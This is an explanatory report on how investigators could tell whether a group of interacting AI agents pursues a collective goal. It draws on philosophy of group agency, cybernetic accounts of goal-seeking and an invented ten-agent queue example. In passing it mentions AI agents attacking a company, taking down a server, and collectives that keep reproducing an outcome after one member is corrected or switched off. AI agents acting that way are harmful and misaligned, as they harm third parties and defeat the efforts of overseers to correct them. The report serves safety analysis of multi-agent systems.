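# How to tell whether a collective of AI systems is pursuing a goal

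## The question, and an example to test

Groups of interacting AI systems sometimes behave as though the group had a goal that nobody gave to any one system. A team of coding programs might keep its backlog at the same length week after week, or a market full of trading programs might drift back to the same price after every shock. One description of such a regularity is that the group is pursuing a goal and will go on pursuing it when circumstances change. Another is that each system does its own small job and the regularity results from their combined behaviour. Both descriptions can fit the same record, so the question is what evidence would favour one over the other.

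A *collective* is a set of interacting AI systems considered as a single candidate for having a goal. The set may include people and tools, and calling it a collective does not presuppose that it has a goal. Each AI system or person in it is a *member*. A *collective goal* is an outcome that the collective as a whole adjusts its behaviour to bring about, whether or not any member aims at it. An outcome may instead have a *member-level explanation*, which accounts for it using only what each member does, wants and sees. These definitions do not depend on whether the systems are conscious or understand anything. A collective goal requires adjustment, which an observer can look for in behaviour.

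### Language-model agents and how they affect one another

Most of the systems at issue in 2026 are language-model agents. A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how surrounding software turns the model into an agent. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with the available tools (a web browser, a code editor, a company database) and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes. An agent sees the results of its actions, so it can try something else when an approach fails. Each running copy counts as a separate agent, even if there are a thousand copies of one model, because each works from its own context, the text available to it.

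One agent affects another through any channel that makes the second agent's behaviour depend on what the first one did. Messages are the obvious channel, but an agent can also be affected by opening a shared file that another agent has changed, whether or not the change was meant as a message. In a market, the channel is the price. *Open Questions In Collective Agency* (Hallgren, 2025) discusses prediction markets, where people and AI traders bet on future events and each bet shifts the price that everybody else sees. Agents with common surroundings also affect one another by using things up, such as the last free slot in a calendar.

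When Reid and colleagues surveyed the industry in mid-2026, deliberate coordination among many agents was still rare. Agents working for different people in the same firm were more likely to encounter each other by chance in a document or codebase. Programming was the exception. For instance, Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool Claude Code describes teams of agents that share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly.

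In another experiment at the same company, the agents didn't even send each other direct messages. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 copies of the model Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. After nearly 2,000 sessions, the team had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

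### Why anyone asks

Safety testers have mostly examined AI systems one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, argues that this practice could miss dangers that exist only at the group level. It distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals.

An emergent capability is something that a group can do and no member can do alone. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, yet the colony builds one. Hammond and colleagues imagine one AI program that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and a third that synthesises chemicals. Together, they might design dangerous compounds that none could design alone.

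An emergent goal is what a group's behaviour is directed at, however strong or weak the group is. Assuming that a termite colony wants a mound helps a good deal in predicting what the colony will do, though assuming the same of a single termite does little to help us predict where it will walk next. Hammond and colleagues treat this predictive usefulness as reason enough to ascribe the goal to the colony.

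Even a thorough programme of capability tests on whole groups would leave open whether a group is pursuing a goal, because evidence for a capability is poor evidence for a goal. In such a test, a tester gives the group a task and sees whether it succeeds. But a group that could build a mound may never set out to build one, and a clumsy group may keep trying for something it never achieves.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues called their discussion of emergent agency "necessarily quite speculative". They could point to termite-inspired robots that built structures without central control, but they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents such as those based on language models. Since OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the idea has reached the general press. In *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, CBS News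 quoted the safety researcher David Scott Krueger, who compared swarms to a bee colony and thought that the colony might be better viewed as a single mind. The article defined a swarm as a group of AIs that work together to accomplish a shared goal. This definition assumes a shared goal, so it cannot help anyone find out whether a group of AI agents has one.

Investigators who mistake the combined effects of members acting separately for a collective goal will waste effort looking for a plan and preparing for resistance that never comes. If they instead overlook a real collective goal, they may correct or switch off the one member that seemed responsible, only for the others to bring about the same result.

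### Outcome, function, shared goal, collective goal

A group can keep producing an outcome without pursuing it, though the two are easy to confuse. The outcome is whatever the members' behaviour adds up to. As an example of a seemingly goal-directed group, Hammond and colleagues describe moderation bots on a large social network that might together systematically push users' political views in one direction, although each bot is programmed only to raise engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. The drift in opinion isn't enough to show that the group is goal-directed, because it might be a side effect of engagement running higher on one side of politics. The case for a collective goal would be much stronger if the bots changed their behaviour whenever opinion started to move back.

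A function is what a designer built something to do. The function of the text files in Carlini's shared folder was to stop two agents from working on the same task, and that would have been true even if the files had failed, because it depends on what Carlini intended. Designers' intentions can suggest where to look for a collective goal, but a group can fail to do what its designer wanted, or come to regulate something no designer had in mind.

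A shared goal is one that every member has. AI agents often share a goal, because they may all be copies of one model with the same instructions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, mentions such copies as the extreme case of a group whose members' goals align. But a shared goal does not guarantee that the group steers towards anything. When Carlini's agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, they all had the same aim and ran into the same bug. Each one fixed it, and then they overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one. Carlini solved the problem by rebuilding the test procedure so that agents worked on different bugs in different files. This adjustment came from outside the collective, unless Carlini counts as a member, and it is hard to say where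 a collective ends.

A group can also pursue something that none of its members pursues. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a standard learning algorithm with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither part is trying to maximise the reward, but the pair behaves very much as if it were, because the critic's ratings come to track the reward and the actor follows the ratings. A member-level explanation of the pair is correct. Describing the pair as a reward-seeker is also correct, and for many purposes it is shorter and more convenient. An argument for a collective goal therefore has to show that the goal belongs in an accurate account of the group, but it need not show that the member-level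 explanation is false.

### Ten agents and a queue

This invented example is simple enough to work out by hand. Ten agents work through a queue of jobs, such as customer requests. *Q* is the number of jobs waiting, and 60 new jobs arrive each hour.

In version A, each agent works faster as the queue gets longer. It completes 1 + 0.05*Q* jobs an hour, so the ten together complete 10 + 0.5*Q*. The queue stops changing when completions match arrivals:

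10 + 0.5*Q* = 60, which gives *Q* = 100.

The queue grows when fewer than 100 jobs are waiting, because jobs arrive faster than the agents finish them, and shrinks when more than 100 are waiting. It therefore settles at 100, with each agent completing six jobs an hour. This length is a by-product of the arrival rate, the number of agents and the speeds at which they work; no rule in version A includes the number 100.

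In version B, each agent completes *b* + 0.05*Q* jobs an hour, where *b* is a number in a shared note that all ten agents can read and change. The agents raise *b* when the queue is above 100 and lower it when the queue is below 100. Once the system settles, the queue stays at 100 and the agents stop changing *b*. At that point *b* must be 1, because the ten agents have to complete 60 jobs an hour between them and 10*b* + 50 = 60. Each agent then completes 1 + 0.05*Q* jobs an hour, which is the rule in version A.

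On a quiet day, the two versions look the same. The queue is the same length, and the agents work at the same speed. Even with a log of every job completed over a year of quiet days, we could not tell them apart. The versions behave differently only when something disturbs the queue or somebody takes agents away.

One can read the rules in an invented example, but a language-model agent has no such rules. Its behavior depends on billions of numerical weights and on whatever text is in its context, so investigators usually have to work from what the agents did and wrote.

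Reading the rules would not quite settle the matter for version B anyway. The number 100 appears in every agent's instructions, so a sceptic can say that B is ten agents with a shared goal and that talk of a collective goal adds nothing. This objection has some merit, but the note links the agents' behaviour. When one of them raises *b*, all ten speed up, including any that have not looked at the queue. Whether that is enough to make the goal the group's own depends on which test one applies.

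### Ideas the tests rely on

An *observation* records what happened while nobody interfered. An *intervention* sets something to a chosen value and lets everything else respond. Suppose a month of logs from version B shows a high number in the note on every day when many jobs arrived. This pattern doesn't show whether the note makes the agents work faster or is just where they write down how busy they are. We can find out by overwriting the note, locking it and counting the completed jobs. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly define an intervention as replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value, while leaving every other rule in force.

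A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a case that did not occur. Sixty jobs arrived between two and three o'clock and the agents finished all of them. How many would they have finished if eighty had arrived? Nobody can rerun that hour, so the answer has to come from a model of how the agents work or from a new trial that resembles the hour closely enough. Claims about goals depend heavily on counterfactuals, because something that pursues an outcome would have acted differently if its usual behaviour had stopped producing it. A stone rolling downhill has no such goal and does not look for a way round a wall. Jørgensen and colleagues use a related condition in their mathematics, counting an agent as non-trivial only if its way of acting would differ between at least two settings of its surroundings.

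A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that an agent favours. For a group that favours a queue of 100, the function could be minus the square of the queue's distance from 100, which gives 0 at 100, −100 at 90 or 110, and −2,500 at 50. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Finding a utility function that fits a group's behaviour proves very little because, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, anything maximises a function that gives every outcome the same number. That description rules nothing out, so it never makes a false prediction.

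A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no member would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is one example and everyone driving on the right is another, because a driver who switched sides alone would risk a collision. Such patterns can last a very long time without anyone aiming for them, so an observer can easily mistake their persistence for a sign of purpose.

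A *probability model* assigns a probability to each thing that might happen, for instance 0.7 to the queue being between 95 and 105 an hour from now. Researchers can use such models to compare rival accounts of a group. One researcher builds a model from a supposed goal, another builds one from the habits of the individual members, and the better predictor is the model that gave the higher probability to what then happened. For the ten agents on a quiet day, models of version A and version B would predict equally well.

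Some proposed tests check whether a group has anything like beliefs and preferences of its own, or whether treating it as if it did improves predictions. Others involve disturbing the outcome, removing members or cutting their communication. Still others involve searching causal models and statistical records for a level at which the group acts as one. Hallgren compares several of the mathematical measures and leaves open whether they would pick out the same groups.

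## What theories of group agency require

Philosophers debated whether groups have goals long before anyone connected language models to one another. Their standard example was the business corporation, which owns property, signs contracts and can outlive its founders. People readily say that a company wants to enter a new market. Peter French argued that a company really is an agent, because its organisational chart and decision rules turn what many employees think and do into one corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that a company has intentions only "as if", because it lacks the conscious mind that lets a person literally have them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews this dispute and related theories, several of which identify features that an investigator could look for in a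 network of AI agents.

### List and Pettit's conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the most systematic of these theories. In List's version, as Fourie reports it, an agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also interact with its surroundings on the basis of both. A firm, a court or a computer could meet these conditions, since none of them requires a brain or consciousness. List means literally that firms and courts can be agents. He argues that social scientists describe such bodies as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of what they do.

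The states and the capacity also have to work together reliably, because a group that does the right thing once may just be lucky. In the ten-agent queue, the representational state is the count of waiting jobs. Suppose the counter wrongly shows fifty jobs too many. In version B, the agents keep raising *b* until the counter reads 100, which leaves 50 jobs in the real queue. The agents act on the count even though it is wrong, which is good evidence that it works as a representation. But version A would also end up with 50 real jobs if its agents read the same counter. Version A still lacks a motivational state, because nothing in it marks 100 as the right length.

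Pettit (2023) separates five elements of group agency: purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing a voice and a capacity for commitment. Purposive flexibility shows most directly in behaviour, as the group keeps finding ways to achieve its purpose when conditions change. The others depend on how the members are organised. The members go along with the arrangement and let something speak for the group, and the group can then commit itself through what that voice says. In a network of AI agents, the voice might be a coordinating agent that posts the team's plan. An investigator could compare the posted plans with what the members did next. If the members ignored the plans, the coordinating agent was not speaking for the group.

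### Three voters and two premises

The group's view has to be constructed because adding up the members' opinions can produce contradictions. Suppose three agents reviewing a software update all accept that they should release it if it fixes the fault and is safe to install, and otherwise hold it back.

| | Does it fix the fault? | Is it safe? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
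| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each agent's answers are consistent, the majority's are not. A group that holds the majority's answers believes that the update works and is safe, believes that it should release any such update, and refuses to release this one. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general version the discursive dilemma and argues that it will arise for any group that avows purposes. He argues that such a group has to hold its collective judgments to the standards of reason, because having consistent members is not enough.

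One way to do this is to vote only on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. The group then releases the update, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Now suppose there is a third premise, that customers know about the update, and each agent rejects a different premise. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the group releases an update that all three agents want to hold back. Voting only on the release avoids this, but leaves the group without a consistent set of reasons for its decision.

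List and Pettit argue that a group can reliably make consistent judgements only if it is able to hold views that most of its members reject. They take this as grounds for treating the group as an agent in its own right.

The first inference is sound, but the second is much weaker. A few lines of code could count the votes on each premise and apply the rule, and the votes and the code would fully explain every decision. The example shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but it leaves open whether the group is pursuing a goal. Agents can also vote strategically. If agent 2 wants to stop the release, it can report that the update does not fix the fault. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and the group holds the update back. Anyone trying to predict the group's decision now has to know what agent 2 wants, so the group-level description is less useful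 than it first appeared.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how people can decide to reason as a group unless they already form an agent that can decide things. With software, an engineer can easily solve this by writing the voting rule, but then the group's consistency is evidence of good engineering. It would be stronger evidence of group agency if agents without such a rule noticed that their joint conclusions conflicted, reopened an earlier question and settled it. Identical copies reading the same text may never need to do this, because they may agree on everything. Causal models can show more exactly which voting rules turn a group into an agent.

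### Shared intentions and joint commitments

Other philosophers start from what goes on in a group's members, such as two people carrying a table downstairs. Michael Bratman argues that each has a plan that interlocks with the other's, and he sees no need for a group mind. John Searle holds that each has a "we-intention", which does not reduce to individual intentions plus beliefs about the other person. Margaret Gilbert holds that the two have made a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone, and so have become a "plural subject". Raimo Tuomela requires that the members act together for the same authoritative group reasons.

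Language-model agents come closest to meeting Bratman's conditions, because he defines intentions largely by what they do. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises these roles. An agent that intends something has to work out how to achieve it, keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and need not intend every side effect it expects. An agent that plans a step, reads the result and tries again when the step fails does at least the first two.

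Interlocking plans are harder to find. Carlini's sixteen agents had the same aim, but their plans clashed and they overwrote one another's fixes to the compiler. It would be better evidence of interlocking plans if an agent dropped part of its plan because another agent had taken it on, then helped that agent when it got stuck.

Agents can also coordinate without any sign of a shared intention. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents worked on their own assigned tasks and had access to a store that nobody had told them was shared. They succeeded jointly only when one agent used what another had left there. After an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing, it went on to read another agent's work in 213 of 215 trials in one implementation of the experiment and in 280 of 286 in the other. The models differed mainly in whether they wrote down an intermediate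 result at all. The experimenters conclude that their measure does not establish any intention to coordinate. Someone who saw only the finished work could easily have thought that the agents had a plan.

Searle's condition may be impossible to check from outside. Agents readily write "we", but they learned from text in which people do the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models actually have intentionality (states that are about something), though people attribute it to them. If models lack intentionality, they have no we-intentions, however well they work together.

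Gilbert's condition has more visible consequences. An investigator could tell one agent to abandon a joint task halfway through, then see whether it asks the others to release it and whether they object. Even a clear result would be open to doubt, since a model might object only out of learned etiquette. A record of the promise also has to remain in the agent's context or in a file, or the agent won't know after a restart that it made one. To test Tuomela's condition, an investigator could give one member a private instruction that conflicts with the team's reasons and see which it follows. If it follows the team's reasons because its developer told it to put the team first, the authority may lie with the developer.

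These accounts describe cooperation well, but they are too narrow to serve as a general test for collective goals, because a network could fail all their conditions and still steer towards an outcome. In the actor and critic example from Jørgensen and colleagues, the pair seeks the reward even though neither part aims at it.

### Is it only a way of talking?

Many philosophers think that group agents are a kind of fiction. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes and rejects three versions of this view: that talk of group agents is metaphor, that it is really about particular individuals, and that a theory of society can do without it. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, has since reopened the question.

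In *The Ontology of Collective Action*, Ludwig starts from grammar to defend the view that only individuals act. "We built a boat" can mean that for each of us there is a boat-building which that person carried out, so that three people built three boats, or that there is one boat-building in which each of us, and nobody else, took part. The two meanings differ only in the order of "for each of us" and "there is a boat-building". In both cases the agents are the individual people, and the sentence doesn't require an extra agent called "we".

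Institutions look like a harder case because their members change. The US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation in 1896 and reversed itself in 1954, when none of the earlier justices was still serving. Ludwig argues that in a sentence like "the Supreme Court reversed itself in 1954", "the Supreme Court" refers to everyone who ever serves on it, and the date picks out those serving when the ruling was made. On his account, the justices of 1954 made the 1954 ruling.

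On this analysis, people can do something together without intending to. Ludwig borrows an example in which two people, unaware of each other, each flip a switch and together set off an alarm. "The agents took down the server" could be true in the same way if a thousand agents each sent a few requests that were harmless on their own. Sentences like this are common in incident reports, but they don't establish that the agents had a collective goal.

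But the grammar does not show that there are no collective goals. Ludwig says his question is whether the truth of such sentences requires group agents, not whether some groups happen to be agents. He also concludes that only individuals are agents, but an analysis of sentences alone cannot establish that. If a thousand agents found new ways to take down the server each time someone repaired it, each request would still come from one agent, but we would also want to know why the requests together kept producing the same result.

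### Do group-level states explain anything?

The other main objection is about explanation. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert accepts that a group has mental states only if those states help to cause and explain what happens. People say, for example, that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, and it hires an engineer called Sally. Committee members voted to hire her, and somebody sent the letter. Rupert argues that once we know what those people thought and did, an intention belonging to Microsoft itself adds nothing to the explanation.

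He makes the same argument about animals. If one site holds eighty percent of the food and another holds twenty, many species divide themselves between the sites in roughly those proportions. Individual behavior can explain this pattern, even though the population seems to be solving a problem. A single great tit already divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site, so the combined visits of a hundred great tits follow the same pattern.

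One objection is that the argument would also count against individual minds. Neurons would presumably explain everything Sally does, yet few people conclude that she has no thoughts. Rupert answers that each of us has first-person evidence of having thoughts. He adds that thoughts and neurons belong to different domains, and that psychology captures patterns neuroscience has no natural way to express. An intention of Microsoft's, however, would belong to the same domain as its employees' intentions and would duplicate them.

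Sprevak and Statham (2015) question whether leaving out group minds makes an explanation simpler. They consider three measures of simplicity and argue that the individual-level explanation is not simpler by any of them.

For AI agents, the duplication objection depends on whether the individual models have beliefs and intentions, and nobody has first-person evidence of a language model's thoughts. If the models do have these states, the case resembles Microsoft's and the objection applies as before. If they don't, the member-level explanation is about weights and text, so a goal ascribed to the group duplicates nothing of the same kind. A sceptic who denies that individual models have minds therefore can't simply use Rupert's argument against groups of them.

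Rupert's challenge is still useful, and he treats the question as an empirical one whose answer could change with new data. To satisfy him, the group's state would have to explain something that the members' states don't. This is a stricter requirement than this report's definition of a collective goal, which a group can meet even when a member-level explanation is complete. Someone who takes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance would require only that attributing a goal to the group improves predictions.

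### From companies to networks of models

List himself compared groups with AI in a 2021 paper, "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence". According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a critical comment on that paper, his main parallel is that groups and autonomous AI systems can both be intentional agents whose actions may not be fully attributable to particular people. This can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fully responsible for a harm that a human would be responsible for causing. List would therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it could function as a moral agent or if somebody had agreed to take on the liability.

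The comment objects that a board controls its company in a way that nobody controls a medical program that keeps changing after it is sold. A company is also made up of its members, whereas a program is not made up of its developers. A network of AI agents fits awkwardly between List's two cases. It has members, but they are programs, and a court can't collect damages from them. An owner or developer could agree to pay for any harm the network causes, which might well be sensible, but the agreement wouldn't help us tell whether the network has a goal.

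Legal status is no better as evidence of a goal, because a legislature could give a network of models the legal standing of a company without knowing what, if anything, the network was trying to do. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. He counts three of the eight combinations as conventional, three as contested and two as controversial. A company is a collective, legal, non-human agent, which is conventional. A network of models held morally responsible as a group would be a collective, moral, non-human agent, which is contested. The typology helps separate legal questions from moral ones, but it is not a test for goals.

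### What to look for in a network of deployed models

An investigator with access to the agents' logs, shared files and instructions could look for the following.

| Account | What would count in its favour | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| French | Rules that turn the members' outputs into one decision, which the members then carry out | An organisational chart that the agents ignore |
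| List and Pettit | A record that the network acts on even when the record is wrong, something that marks how things should be, and action that fits both in unfamiliar conditions | Consistent output from a vote-counting script |
| Pettit | A coordinating agent whose announcements the members accept and carry out | Status reports that have no effect |
| Bratman | Agents that change their plans to fit one another's and help one another finish | Identical instructions, or one agent happening on another's notes |
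| Searle | A we-intention in each member, with no agreed outward sign | Messages that use the word "we" |
| Gilbert | An agent that asks for release before leaving a joint task, and others that object if it simply leaves | Learned politeness |
| Tuomela | Members that follow the group's reasons over conflicting private instructions | A developer's order to put the team first |
| Ludwig | For a joint action, a contribution from each member; for a group agent, something beyond the truth of "they did it" | A headline with a plural subject |
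| Rupert | A state of the network that explains behaviour which the members' states do not | A pattern that results from adding up what each member does |

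## Holding a variable steady against disturbance

Purposive flexibility is the easiest of Pettit's conditions to check from outside. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s, tried to define goal-seeking by such flexibility alone. To apply their criteria, an investigator needs a record of how some variable behaved after a *perturbation*, a deliberate or accidental disturbance of the system or its surroundings. The investigator doesn't have to decide whether the system has beliefs, which is convenient when studying groups of AI agents. But some objects that few people would credit with a goal also meet the criteria.

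### Homeostasis and equifinality

*Homeostasis* means keeping a variable within limits by counteracting disturbances. The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word for processes in the body. In *Design for a Brain*, the psychiatrist Ashby (1952) gives the example of glucose, whose concentration in the blood should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. If it drops below about 0.07 percent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and the person also gets hungry. If it climbs too high, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver takes up glucose, and the kidneys excrete some of the surplus.

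Cannon argued that a steady value in a living body is evidence that something keeps it steady, because the body is made of unstable material and its surroundings constantly disturb it. The inference fails without such disturbances. If a queue stays at 100 jobs on a quiet day, that isn't evidence of regulation, because nothing has pushed it away from 100.

The investigator also has to choose a variable to watch. In animals, Ashby singles out the variables closely tied to survival, which he calls *essential variables*. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury will soon kill him. Ashby would identify these variables by pushing each variable far from its usual value and seeing whether the animal recovers or turns into something very different. A group of AI agents has no agreed counterpart to death, though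 free-energy accounts, which start from self-maintenance, try to supply one. The choice is therefore harder, and an investigator may well watch the wrong variable.

*Equifinality* means reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy took examples from embryology, such as a normal sea urchin larva developing from either a whole egg or half of a divided one. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directed behaviour similarly, as a process that takes many initial states to a few final ones. A single success therefore doesn't prove that a system is pursuing a goal. A car that travels from one place to another once may not be self-driving, but the evidence that it is gets stronger if it arrives from arbitrary starting points through varying traffic.

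Samengo also shows how easily an observer can credit the wrong system with a goal. In one example, a demon operates a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only to the left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up in the left chamber. An observer who leaves out the demon could describe the gas as wanting to shrink. Similarly, a group of agents could look purposeful if an unnoticed human supervisor kept correcting its work.

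A marble in a bowl meets both criteria, because it rolls back to the bottom when pushed in any direction. Ashby accepted this kind of result. He was willing to say that a pendulum seeks the centre, since a force pulls it back from either side, provided that nobody read any metaphysics into the phrase. He also claimed that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one move towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states. But plenty of systems do settle down, and groups often reach stable outcomes that nobody is aiming at, so a return to the same value is weak evidence of a goal.

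Ashby shows that two systems that are unstable on their own can form a stable whole, and that two stable systems can form an unstable one. So we can't tell whether a group of agents will hold a variable steady by testing them one at a time.

### Ultrastability and the homeostat

An *ultrastable* system has two feedback loops. The first deals with everyday disturbances. The second changes the first loop's settings when an essential variable leaves its limits, and keeps changing them until the variable stays within limits.

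Ashby built a machine of this kind, the *homeostat*, from four connected units. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top and sent the other three units a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, which turned their magnets. Before reaching a magnet, each current passed through components that fixed its direction and strength. A rotary switch on each unit could select these components from 25 positions, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back.

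In one demonstration, Ashby connected two of the units and then reversed the connection through which the first magnet acted on the second. Both magnets swung away from the centre. The switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to be stable because it reversed the second magnet's effect on the first, which compensated for Ashby's change. When he reversed the same connection again, the switch moved three steps before reaching a stable setting.

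He also tried a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. With three units running, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable and then found settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

An ordinary autopilot cannot change its own settings. If a mechanic connected it to the wing flaps backwards, it would respond to a slight roll by increasing the roll until the aircraft crashed. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but it would change its settings once the roll reached the limit.

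This kind of recovery is better evidence of a goal than an ordinary return to equilibrium, because the system gives up a way of working that no longer produces the outcome, but it is not evidence of planning. According to Complexity Digest's *[Classics] Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), Ashby attributed the machine's novel behaviour entirely to its random settings and rejected any innate tendency to reorganise. Someone who saw only the magnets might easily have thought the units had worked out a solution together.

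In version B of the ten-agent queue, the agents change *b*, the number in the shared note, but this does not make the system ultrastable. Whether these changes count as a second loop depends on the timescale, as Di Paolo (2006) observes of ultrastable systems generally, because a setting that looks fixed over a few minutes may be an ordinary variable over a day. But suppose a software update makes the agents treat a higher *b* as an instruction to slow down. When the queue grows, they raise *b*, which makes the queue grow faster. Version B then fails in the same way as the autopilot. To be ultrastable, it would need a further rule, such as trying a different way of using the note whenever the queue passes 300.

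An investigator could test language-model agents this way by reversing one of their arrangements and watching whether they replace it. Carlini's agents did not replace the arrangement that led them to overwrite one another's fixes, so Carlini had to replace it.

### Directive correlation

The homeostat's success depends on a match between its settings and its wiring. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff defined goal-directed behaviour by a match of this sort between a response and the circumstances it has to deal with. The definition involves four things:

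- *C*, an earlier event or condition, which Sommerhoff calls the coenetic variable;
- *E*, the state of the surroundings at a later time;
- *R*, the system's response at that same later time;
- *G*, an outcome that comes after both.

The response is *directively correlated* with the surroundings, with respect to *G*, if two conditions hold over some range of possible values of *C*. First, any change of *C* within the range changes both *E* and *R*. Second, *E* and *R* lead to *G* whenever they come from the same value of *C*, but not when they come from different values.

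Ashby's example of an automatic anti-aircraft gun fits this definition. The aircraft's course when the radar detects it is *C*. That course determines where the aircraft will be a few seconds later (*E*) and, through the radar, where the gun sends its shell (*R*). The outcome *G* is a hit. If the aircraft had been on another course, both it and the shell would have gone elsewhere. A gun fixed in one position might also hit an aircraft, but it would have fired in the same direction whatever the aircraft did.

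The definition makes a counterfactual claim, so one hit cannot establish it, and the investigator has to vary the course and fire again.

Sommerhoff's definition also answers an old objection to goal-directed explanations. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who says many scientists reject such explanations because they take them to mean that future events help to bring themselves about. In Sommerhoff's definition, an earlier event causes both the aim and the position of the target, and the hit does not cause the aim.

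Goal-directedness is then a matter of degree, measured by the range of *C* over which the match holds. A gun that can follow aircraft at up to 800 kilometres an hour is more goal-directed, with respect to hitting aircraft, than one that loses them at 400. Conant and Ashby consider Sommerhoff's scheme perhaps the most general approach to regulation. In their version, the observer starts with the set of all events that might occur, such as everything that could happen at an airport, and marks out the good events, which effective regulation would ensure. The observer has to specify the good events before applying the scheme, and the degree of goal-directedness depends on that choice.

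Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose two other measures of degree. *Persistence* is how much more likely than chance a system is to move towards the goal after a perturbation. *Plasticity* concerns how much its path lengthens when it starts further away, compared with the path of something that heads straight for the goal. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and to a person following a heat gradient. The measures seem partly independent, so a group might always turn back in the right direction and still take a very roundabout route. Lee and McShea set no threshold score for having a goal, and they designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. For a disputed group, the measures can show how strongly it tends towards an outcome, but not whether that outcome is a goal.

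### Nagel's requirement and four test cases

The marble nearly satisfies Sommerhoff's definition too. A push to the left puts it on the left side of the bowl and also determines that gravity will pull it to the right. A push to the right does the opposite, and either way the marble ends up at the bottom.

Nagel ruled out such cases by adding a requirement. According to *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, he held that a goal-directed process must be plastic and persistent, and that the variables controlling it must be independent of one another over their normal range. *Телеология и Живот* ("Teleology and Life") traces the independence requirement to Sommerhoff, who called it orthogonality. Nagel's example is the water content of the blood, which the body keeps at about 90 percent. The kidneys remove water and other tissues can release it. No law of nature fixes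 the rate of release given the rate of removal, so their coordination needs an explanation. The marble in the bowl involves no such coordination, because its position fixes the force on it.

| | Does it return after a perturbation? | Does it change its own settings when that fails? | Are the controlling variables independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No; its position fixes the force that returns it |
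| Pendulum | Yes, and friction brings it to rest | No | No, for the same reason |
| Thermostat | Yes, within the heater's power | No; if an installer reverses one part, the temperature runs away | Yes; only the wiring ties the heater to the temperature |
| Ant colony moving its larvae | Yes, while the nest has a suitable chamber | Possibly, if it abandons the nest | Yes; nothing in physics puts larvae in the right chamber |

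Nagel's requirement separates the marble and pendulum from the thermostat and ants, which is where most people would draw the line. The biologist Ernst Mayr drew it in nearly the same place by distinguishing behaviour that an internal program controls from behaviour that follows from natural laws alone. Mayr's version is of little use here because AI agents are themselves programs, so every group of them contains programs.

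Directive correlation can also appear in a collective when each member is pursuing the goal on its own. Workers in many ant species carry larvae to warmer or cooler chambers as the temperature in the nest changes. The morning sun heats the upper chambers and, through the ants, causes the larvae to be lower down, which is a good case of directive correlation. But each ant might carry any larva it finds towards a comfortable temperature. Every worker would then be regulating the larvae's temperature, and the colony would be doing so only in the sense that its workers were.

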